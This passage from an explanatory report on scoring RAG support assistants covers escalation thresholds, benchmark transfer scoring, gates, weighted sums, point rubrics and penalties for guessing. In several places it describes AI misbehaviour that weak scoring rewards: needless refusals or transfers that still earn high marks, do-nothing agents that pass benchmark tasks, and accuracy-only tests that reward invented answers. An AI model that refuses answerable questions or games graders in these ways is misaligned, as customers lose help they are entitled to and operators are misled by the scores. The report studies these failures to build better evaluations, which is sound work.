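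In each trial, the model first made a prediction using a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 received a loan. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct.

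| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. These trials did not mention costs, so no single threshold was correct. But the thresholds vary so widely that swapping one model for another could change the number of escalations several-fold with the same prompt. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

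The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These estimates averaged 76% to 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78% only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator should therefore check calibration for each type of question.

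The researchers then tried stating the costs to two models and letting them reason for longer. The figures are the share of decisions in which the model chose the lower-cost option at a cost ratio of 4.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Fine-tuning helped more than either, using worked examples that showed the model how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in 98–100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

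This result is weaker evidence about document assistants than it seems. The fine-tuned model had learned to do the arithmetic on an accuracy figure it was given, and a support assistant receives no such figure. Without it, the model made up an accuracy, usually 75–85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. All the tasks were also choices between two options, whereas an answer from documents can contain several claims and be partly right.

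The operator can estimate how often the assistant is right from its own scored conversations. If the broadband assistant has been right on 92% of questions about bills and 70% of questions about moving home, a threshold of 75% means it should answer the billing questions and escalate those about moving home. The points in a scoring scheme also imply a threshold, so they should match the operator's costs.

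### What happened after escalation at Alibaba

A field experiment in China offers some evidence on how hand-offs to a human affect customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 680,676 support chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The company randomly assigned 647 support workers to two groups. One group handled every chat themselves. The other supervised an AI agent that dealt with certain standard issues, and these workers took over when a monitoring algorithm raised an alert or when they chose to.

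The AI agent handled 11,069 chats. The researchers matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the first group had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
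| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the AI agent could not solve a problem, passing the chat to a worker preserved the quality of service but took longer than having a worker handle it from the start. When the algorithm waited for signs of frustration before alerting a worker, the outcome was worse on every measure. These alerts tended to come late in the chat, and workers put in less effort after them. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find information or propose solutions, although they showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

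Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that early intervention is what matters, but the experiment randomised workers, not the timing or type of escalation. Customers who became angry with the AI agent may have been harder to satisfy anyway, and matching on the available data can't rule this out. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and the AI agent dates from 2024.

The results still suggest two changes to an escalation score. The scorer should record how many turns passed before the hand-off, because a yes-or-no verdict gives a late hand-off the same mark as a prompt one. Under the policy in SCOPE, for example, an assistant gets full marks for waiting until the customer has asked three times, by which point the customer may be too annoyed for a human to help. The scorer also shouldn't treat a chat as successful just because it wasn't escalated. Customers whose chats stayed with the AI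 agent gave much lower ratings, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

### How tau-bench and its successors treat transfers

The best-known tests of customer-service agents mostly ignore whether a transfer was right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents talk to simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, some of which change the company's database. The score for each conversation is:

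reward = database score × information score

The database score is 1 if the database ends up in exactly the expected state and 0 otherwise. The information score is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required piece of information, such as a refund amount, and 0 otherwise.

The agent also has a tool for transferring the customer to a human, but using it does not change the database. If the right response is to reject a request and the task requires no particular information, the agent gets full marks for rejecting it, for transferring the customer needlessly or for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks.

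The successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses its airline tasks, keeps the same kind of reward. It also has an LLM judge assess compliance with the policy, but gives the verdict no weight. *XYEval* (2026) contains an example of what this scoring can miss. A customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent correctly declines because the policy forbids it, but transfers the customer as soon as they insist on a supervisor. The database is the same as if the agent had kept declining. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also identifies tasks that call for a refusal as the ones where scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour diverge.

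The opposite problem arises when the task requires a change to the database. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a version closer to a RAG assistant, in which a bank's agent has to find its procedures among 698 documents. The best result was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. Even with the right documents supplied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 39.7%. Because the score depends on the final state of the database, an agent that could not find the procedure and passed the customer to a human would get zero, the same as one that closed the wrong account.

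An LLM judge can read the conversation and take transfers into account, but its verdicts may be inconsistent. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested agents on telephone support, where a customer with a locked SIM card has to be transferred to a human. Both judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave contradictory verdicts on similar conversations. Sometimes they passed the agent for finding the cause and transferring the customer, and sometimes they failed it because a human had to finish the job. Adding a rule about locked SIM cards to the rubric resolved two of the disputed cases but left three unresolved.

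GPT-5 was the more lenient judge, with pass rates up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's. It tended to rate the agent as having tried everything, so it credited some unjustified transfers. These inconsistencies affect the scores for hard tasks most, because hard tasks lead to more transfers.

A better approach is to label each test conversation beforehand as requiring, permitting or forbidding a transfer, then compare the label with the action log. Code can do this comparison, so the judge is needed only when a transfer is optional.

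### What a hand-off message should contain

A transfer can be warranted and real but still leave the customer explaining everything again. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the support worker who takes over sees the customer's question, the relevant part of the conversation, the reply the assistant attempted and the evidence it had retrieved. A message from the broadband assistant with the same elements might read:

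> The customer wants to use their router in Spain for two weeks in May and asks whether it will connect. I searched for "router abroad" and found "Moving home" and "Setting up your router", which do not cover this. I told the customer that our articles do not cover it and offered a transfer, which they accepted.

The scorer can check a message like this one item at a time.

| Item | Compare with |
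|---|---|
| States the customer's question and any details they gave | Conversation |
| Gives the reason for the hand-off | Operator's escalation rule |
| Lists what the assistant searched for and found | Action log |
| Reports what the assistant told the customer | Conversation |
| Adds nothing unsupported | Conversation, articles and log |

The last item checks groundedness against a wider set of sources. If the message told the colleague that the customer's router was faulty when the customer had only asked about Spain, the colleague might start by arranging a replacement. Omissions matter as much as additions. A message that leaves out the dates can be fully grounded, but the colleague still has to ask for them. A practical measure of omissions is how often staff ask for something the customer has already provided.

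Staff can also help score the decision to escalate. Wu and colleagues show the support worker up to 50 help articles from the search and let them mark one that would have solved the problem. If the worker marks one, the assistant could have avoided the hand-off, and the system ranked the articles badly or chose the wrong one. If the worker marks none, the search missed the right article or the company needs to write it.

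## Combining the verdicts into one score

A team choosing between two versions of an assistant usually wants one number, but the verdicts on groundedness, instructions, refusal and escalation often conflict. Published benchmarks combine them in four main ways: gates, ordered comparison, weighted sums, and points with deductions.

### Gates

Gates combine in the same way as the strict score for instructions, so a single failure sets the whole score to zero:

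score = check₁ × check₂ × … × checkₙ

Google's FACTS Grounding test counts a reply as accurate only if it is fully grounded in the supplied document and also addresses the request. Each of the test's 1,719 requests comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. Version 2, from December 2025, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and averages their results (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025).

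The second gate is needed because a model can pass the first by giving almost no information. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded in the financial report but gives no reasons.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports first-version scores for nine models with and without the second gate. The gate lowered their average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 85.8% to 85.6% without the gate, but trailed it by 82.9% to 83.6% with the gate. Both gaps are within the margin of error. A stricter gate might have had a larger effect, since a reply failed only if all three judges agreed that it did not address the request.

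These are some of the version 2 scores, with margins of error of about two to three points. All of these models now have successors.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
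| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are not comparable with those from version 1, which used the same requests but different judges and judge instructions.

The main weakness of gates is that the total doesn't show what went wrong or how badly. On the FACTS team's image test, which also has two gates, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both 46.9% of the time and GPT-5 44.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro more often included the essential facts (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 58.8%), so their developers would need to work on different problems.

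The second FACTS gate fails replies that decline to answer, which is reasonable because every FACTS request can be answered from its document. The broadband company also gets questions that its articles don't cover, so the same gate would fail the correct refusal about using a router in Spain. For a test set with both kinds of question, the gate should require the response that each question's label specifies.

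### Ordered comparison

Some benchmarks only decide which of two replies is better. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, point out that separate scores may not settle this, because one reply can be more relevant and the other more faithful. Their test of LLM judges, ContextualJudgeBench, uses a fixed order of criteria:

1. Did each reply answer or refuse as it should have?
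2. If both answered, which is better grounded?
3. If they are equally grounded, which is more complete?
4. If they are equally complete, which is more concise?

The rule works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If reply A has verdicts a₁, a₂, … and reply B has b₁, b₂, …, then:

A beats B if aₖ > bₖ at the first k where aₖ and bₖ differ

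However complete a reply is, this cannot make up for worse groundedness.

LLM judges do poorly at following the procedure. ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of replies, and a judge must choose the correct reply twice, with the order swapped the second time, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. On questions about documents, it preferred an answer to a needless refusal 96.0% of the time, but preferred a correct refusal to an invented answer only 48.4% of the time. When the replies differed only in conciseness, it scored 15.3%, which is worse than guessing and probably reflects a preference for longer replies.

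The judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether six of the judges relied on the right criterion in their explanations. Counting only the correct verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. It is therefore safer to have the judge assess each criterion separately and let code apply the order of the criteria.

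### LegalRewardBench

Franzone, Noël and colleagues took this approach in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026). They built LegalRewardBench from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, to train and test reward models. A reward model scores replies so that developers can train another model to earn higher scores.

The researchers gave each question six contexts of ten passages. Three contexts contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, and the researchers excluded everything from the same topic section so that the answer could not appear. They chose the distractors at random, with BM25, a keyword search, or with Nomic, a search tool that compares meanings. Four open models answered every question from every context, producing 2,400 replies.

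| Source of distractors | Ideal answers, with the right passage | Correct refusals, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Search by meaning (Nomic) | 57.5% | 73.8% |

An ideal answer is fully grounded, correct and complete. Distractors on related subjects did more harm than random ones, especially to refusals. This is further evidence that off-topic material makes a refusal test too easy. The models also did not attempt an answer 18.8% of the time when given only the right passage.

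GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the replies. When the context was answerable, replies were ranked first by whether they gave an answer, then by groundedness, correctness and completeness. For unanswerable contexts, only refusal counted. Comparing every pair of replies to the same question and context gave 3,600 results. Two-thirds were ties, and the rest became 1,220 training and test pairs.

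The first criterion decided 957 of those pairs (78%), while completeness decided 38 (3%). Criteria low on the list rarely matter, which is a general weakness of ordered comparison. But the ordering also made the results less dependent on the choice of judge. Four judges almost always agreed on whether a reply was a refusal (a kappa of 0.998), but agreed much less on groundedness (0.379). Even so, labels from the other judges preserved the winner in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%.

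The pairs also had a length bias. Refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and the answers paired with them about 94 to 104. A common way to turn a language model into a reward model is to add up the log probabilities of the tokens in a reply r:

score = log p(r₁) + log p(r₂) + … + log p(r_T)

Log probabilities are never positive, so longer replies tend to score lower when they are summed. If every token had a probability of 0.6, an 11-token refusal would score about −5.6 and a 94-token answer about −48, so the refusal would score higher whether or not it was right. Averaging per token removes this effect. Franzone and colleagues used the average when testing on LegalRewardBench, but their training method still relied on the sum.

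A small model, Ministral-8B, therefore rewrote the short replies at greater length and was then trained as a reward model. The table shows how often it preferred the right reply, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| General pairs and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| General pairs and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

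Adding the original legal pairs to the general ones did not help, whereas adding the rewritten pairs raised accuracy by about 17 points. But the rewriting changed more than length. When the rejected reply was a needless refusal, the instruction was to replace it with a confident answer from general knowledge, so those pairs now test for unsupported claims instead of over-refusal. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way as the training pairs, which probably made them easier for the trained model. On ContextualJudgeBench, whose pairs kept their original wording, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7%, a smaller but more convincing gain.

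### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

UAEval4RAG's joint score is a weighted sum of two averages over a whole test, but an evaluation can also compute a weighted sum for each reply. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) describe a rubric for technical support at Dell in which GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 to 1 on eight metrics. They tried it on two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, using 237 short queries and 232 long ones.

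| Metric | Weight | gpt-oss, short | Llama, short | gpt-oss, long | Llama, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Relevant passages retrieved | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sufficient context | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Right type of answer | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Error codes, versions and commands intact | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
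| Right problem identified | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Steps fit the case and the procedure | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.74** | **0.72** | **0.81** | **0.71** |

The last metric catches errors that a groundedness check can miss. In one example, the retrieved article says to install software version 2.14 before applying a firmware patch, but the assistant recommends applying the patch straight away. The search found the right article, but following the assistant's advice could cause the customer's update to fail.

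To discourage generous scoring, the judge looks for the most serious problem on each metric before picking a score from the matching band.

| Band | Score |
|---|---|
| Severe failure | 0.00–0.30 |
| Moderate failure | 0.31–0.60 |
| Minor issues | 0.61–0.85 |
| No meaningful issues | 0.86–1.00 |

(The main text of the paper instead applies four differently named bands to the total.)

The main weakness of a weighted sum is that good scores can make up for a terrible one, and the bands do not fix this. Suppose a reply gives a wrong command that could wipe a customer's disk, but is perfect on the other seven metrics. It scores 0.90, which would count as "no meaningful issues" if the bands applied to the total. A reply with zero for groundedness and full marks elsewhere scores 0.80.

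Chhabra and colleagues checked whether their conclusions depended on the weights by trying equal weights and a version that gave more weight to retrieval. Gpt-oss stayed ahead on long queries, and the totals typically changed by less than 3%. Both changes to the weights were fairly mild, though. Llama was better grounded on short queries, so it would take the lead there if groundedness had a weight above about 0.37 and the other weights shrank in proportion. The difference on short queries was not statistically significant to begin with (p = 0.65, compared with 0.001 on long queries).

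They also repeated the scoring with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Gpt-oss still came out ahead, even though Llama was also one of the models being judged. But the scores were lower. On long queries, gpt-oss fell from 0.81 to 0.71, so a company that required a score above 0.75 would have approved it with the original judge but rejected it with Llama. In a check on 60 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 84–91% of the time on the three metrics they reviewed.

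The sufficient-context scores in the table suggest that the metrics are not fully independent. Both models used the same retrieval system, so these scores should be nearly identical, but on long queries they were 0.74 and 0.65. The judge may have rated the passages higher when it rated the answer higher. An operator can avoid this by having the judge score the retrieved passages once for each question, without seeing any answer.

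An average can also rank the wrong system first for a particular job. The overall FACTS Score gives equal weight to groundedness, memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 62.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher on groundedness, which matters most for a support assistant.

### Points with deductions

Rubrics can also award points for good features and deduct them for faults. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of health conversations, is the best-known example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a criterion with negative points describes a fault. The score for a reply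 is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

The negative criteria are left out of the denominator, so a faultless and complete reply scores exactly 1.

In one example, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
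| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Without the negative criterion, it would have been 7 out of 25, or 0.28. The rubric effectively counts the missing call for help twice, since the reply fails to earn 10 points and then loses another 10. That may be right for an emergency. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, does something similar with a single safety criterion that gives 6 points for a pass and −5 for a failure.

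How negative scores are handled also affects the average. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging first and limiting only the average to between 0 and 1. If the haemophilia reply and another reply scored −0.12 and 0.80, the first method would give an average of 0.40 and the second 0.34. The second is better for finding harmful replies, because under the first a dangerous reply lowers the average no more than a useless one does.

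Deductions still allow good features to make up for faults, and a point system can reward length as well. A longer reply has more chances to include something on the list. For newer versions of HealthBench, developers therefore report a score adjusted for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses c = 0.0000784 for the test's hard subset. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters there, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 16 points out of 100, to 25.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 1,700 characters, and its score rose by about 2 points, to 41.2. These figures imply that KMed-31B would have led by about 42 to 39 without the adjustment.

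### Four replies under four schemes

The choice of scheme can matter even for a simple question. Suppose the broadband customer asks, "Can I cancel after ten days, and will I be charged?", and four versions of the assistant reply:

- **No article named:** "Yes, you may cancel within 14 days, so ten days is in time. A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment."
- **Invented fee:** "Yes. According to 'Cancelling your broadband', you may cancel within 14 days, so ten days is in time. A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment. The fee is £50."
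- **Refusal:** "Our articles do not cover that. Would you like me to pass you to a member of our team?"
- **Vague:** "According to 'Cancelling your broadband', there is a time limit for cancelling, and a fee can apply in some cases."

The weighted sum gives groundedness a weight of 0.5, instructions 0.3 and helpfulness 0.2. Groundedness is the share of claims that the article supports, and the refusal gets 1 because it makes no claims that the judge checks. Three instructions apply to an answerable question: name the article, stay under 80 words and promise no refund. Helpfulness is the share of the customer's two questions that the reply answers.

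| Reply | Groundedness | Instructions | Helpfulness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article named | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Invented fee | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Refusal | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

In an illustrative rubric for the point system, an answer earns 5 points for confirming that ten days is within the time limit, 3 for explaining when a fee may apply and 2 for naming the article. It loses 6 for stating an unsupported price. The two gates come from FACTS, and the ordered comparison follows ContextualJudgeBench.

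| Reply | Gates | Ordered comparison | Weighted sum | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article named | 1 | 1st | 0.90 (1st) | 0.8 (1st) |
| Invented fee | 0 | 3rd | 0.875 (2nd) | 0.4 (2nd) |
| Refusal | 0 | 4th | 0.70 (4th) | 0 (4th) |
| Vague | 0 | 2nd | 0.80 (3rd) | 0.2 (3rd) |

The reply that names no article ranks first under all four schemes, but they rank the other replies differently. Ordered comparison puts the vague reply above the one with the invented fee because it checks groundedness before completeness. The weighted sum and the points reverse that order because they give credit for the correct parts of the reply with the invented fee. The gates treat the last three replies as equally bad. If the company added a gate for following every instruction, all four replies would score zero.

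Ordered comparison also ranks the invented fee above the refusal, because the first criterion penalises any refusal of an answerable question. The company might reasonably prefer the refusal, since it offers a human who could give the right answer, while a customer told the fee is £50 has no reason to doubt it. Putting groundedness first would swap these two replies and leave the others in place.

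The weighted sum is sensitive to how each part is scored. The next table shows the sum with the same weights when groundedness, instructions or both are scored pass/fail.

| Groundedness | Instructions | No article named | Invented fee | Refusal | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | **0.90** | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Pass/fail | Share | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share | Pass/fail | 0.70 | **0.875** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
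| Pass/fail | Pass/fail | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.80** |

With the same weights, any of three replies can rank first, depending on how each part is scored. The third row is the most worrying because it combines strict scoring of instructions with lenient scoring of groundedness, so inventing a fee lowers the score less than forgetting to name the article. A team that publishes its weights should therefore also publish how it scores each part.

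### Why a refusal can score well

The refusal scores 0.70 in the first table even though it doesn't help the customer. It gets 0.5 for making no unsupported claims and 0.2 for being short and not promising a refund. An assistant that refused every answerable question this way would average 0.70, which might look acceptable on a dashboard.

The result depends on how the scorer handles a reply with no claims. If groundedness counts as zero, as it could under RAGAS, the refusal scores 0.20, but the same rule would also lower the scores of correct refusals. The scorer could instead leave groundedness out and divide by the remaining weights, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40. Groundedness can't distinguish a correct refusal from a wrong one, so the most reliable solution is to check first whether the reply gives the expected response. The refusal then fails on the cancellation question and passes on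 the question about Spain.

The point system avoids the problem in this example because it awards points only for what the reply contains. It would have the same problem if the rubric awarded points for avoiding faults, such as 2 points for not promising a refund. It is better to deduct points for promising a refund, so that an empty reply gets no points.

### Choosing a scheme for release, diagnosis or training

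Gates suit release decisions best, because a pass has a clear meaning and high scores on other checks cannot offset a serious fault. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two medical benchmarks, PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench, in which a case succeeds only if every check passes. A company should keep the number of gates small and report how many replies fail each one. Chhabra and colleagues suggest approving releases with a threshold on their weighted sum, but that sum can give 0.90 to a reply with a dangerous command, so it is not safe for this purpose unless a gate is applied first.

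The separate scores are more useful for diagnosis than any total. In Dell's rubric, low scores on both retrieval metrics suggest a problem with the search, while good groundedness with poor helpfulness suggests that the model has the right information but presents it badly. A weighted sum can still help a team notice a change since last week, provided that someone then checks the separate scores.

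Training needs a score that separates bad replies from each other, and gates often don't provide one. With the two FACTS gates, a model learns that the first broadband reply is better than the other three, but not whether inventing a fee is worse than refusing. Ordered comparison ranks all four replies, so it produces six pairs for preference training instead of three. Points also give a graded signal and show how large each difference is. Both methods need checking for length bias before training.

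A rising total during training can also hide new problems. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that the starting model lost points on HealthBench mostly by leaving things out and rarely by triggering deductions. The developers trained it on examples that included what it had left out, which raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601. But its score on a subset of conversations fell by 0.252, so they undid the change. They then removed medical chart template boilerplate from the examples and shortened the training run, and the model reached 0.634.

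## Setting the size of the penalties

Any scheme that gives points for answers and refusals sets a confidence threshold. Answering earns more on average than refusing only when the probability of being right is above that threshold. A team that chooses its points without working out the threshold may reward guessing or refusing without meaning to.

### The threshold in a point scheme

Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a refusal *b* and a wrong answer *c*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Answering pays when this is more than *b*, which rearranges to:

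p > (b − c) ÷ (a − c)

Many schemes give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −h for a wrong answer. The rule then becomes:

p > h ÷ (1 + h)

The threshold depends only on the gaps between the points. A scheme of 1, 0 and −1 has a threshold of 50%, and so does a scheme of 1, 0.5 and 0, so partial credit for refusing has the same effect as a penalty for being wrong. The simplest way to set a threshold *t* is to give 1 for a right answer, *t* for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. (The cost rule for escalation follows from the same reasoning, with pounds in place of points.)

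An early RAG benchmark, *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one, on the grounds that a wrong answer harms users' trust more than no answer. If a correct answer earns full credit, answering scores better on average than not answering when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. If the model can earn at most half credit, this threshold rises to 67%, since 0.5p has to exceed 1 − p. CRAG's automatic scoring merged the top two grades, so its threshold is 50%.

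### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0%, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still invent facts after developers have trained them not to. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on an accuracy test it scores better on average than "I don't know".

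The argument applies to whole leaderboards as well as single questions. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The second will have higher accuracy because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

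Retrieval leaves a model with fewer questions on which it has to guess, but does not change the incentive to guess when the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, so better search cannot remove the problem entirely.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. They tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and explain that a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Solving the earlier formula for *h* gives the same penalty. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

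| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The preprint lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%. A later version of the paper appeared in Nature in April 2026. The guide to that version's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which match the formula.

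### Does stating the penalty help?

Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have stated their penalties in advance. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests for language models should do the same, because an unstated penalty leaves it unclear how cautious a model should be. Suppose assistant X answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 80 right, while assistant Y answers 70, gets 65 right and refuses the other 30.

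| Penalty | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 9 | −100 | 20 |

If the test instructions don't include the penalty, neither X nor Y can be the best assistant at every penalty level. A model given the penalty can behave like X when it is low and like Y when it is high.

The Nature paper's experiments tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The researchers also tried a safeguard that asks each question twice and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagree.

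*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, summarises the results. All four models refused more often when the prompt stated the scoring rule. The safeguard reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones. It raised the models' net scores when the prompt stated the rule and lowered them when the prompt did not. SimpleQA supplies no documents, so the models answered from what they had learned in training, and the results may not apply to answers based on retrieved passages.

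An operator can put the threshold in the system prompt. The broadband company could tell its assistant to answer only if it is at least 75% sure that the articles support the answer. Scoring the replies with a penalty of 3 would then encourage the same behaviour as the instruction.

### Adding the context to the score

A scheme that scores every refusal 0, as CRAG does, does not distinguish a correct refusal from an over-refusal, in which the model refuses although the retrieved pages contain the answer. This matters in CRAG because the first five web pages contained the answer to only about 69% of the questions.

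If each question has a label for whether its context is sufficient, the score can treat the two kinds of refusal differently:

| | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** | +1 if right, −h if wrong | −r |
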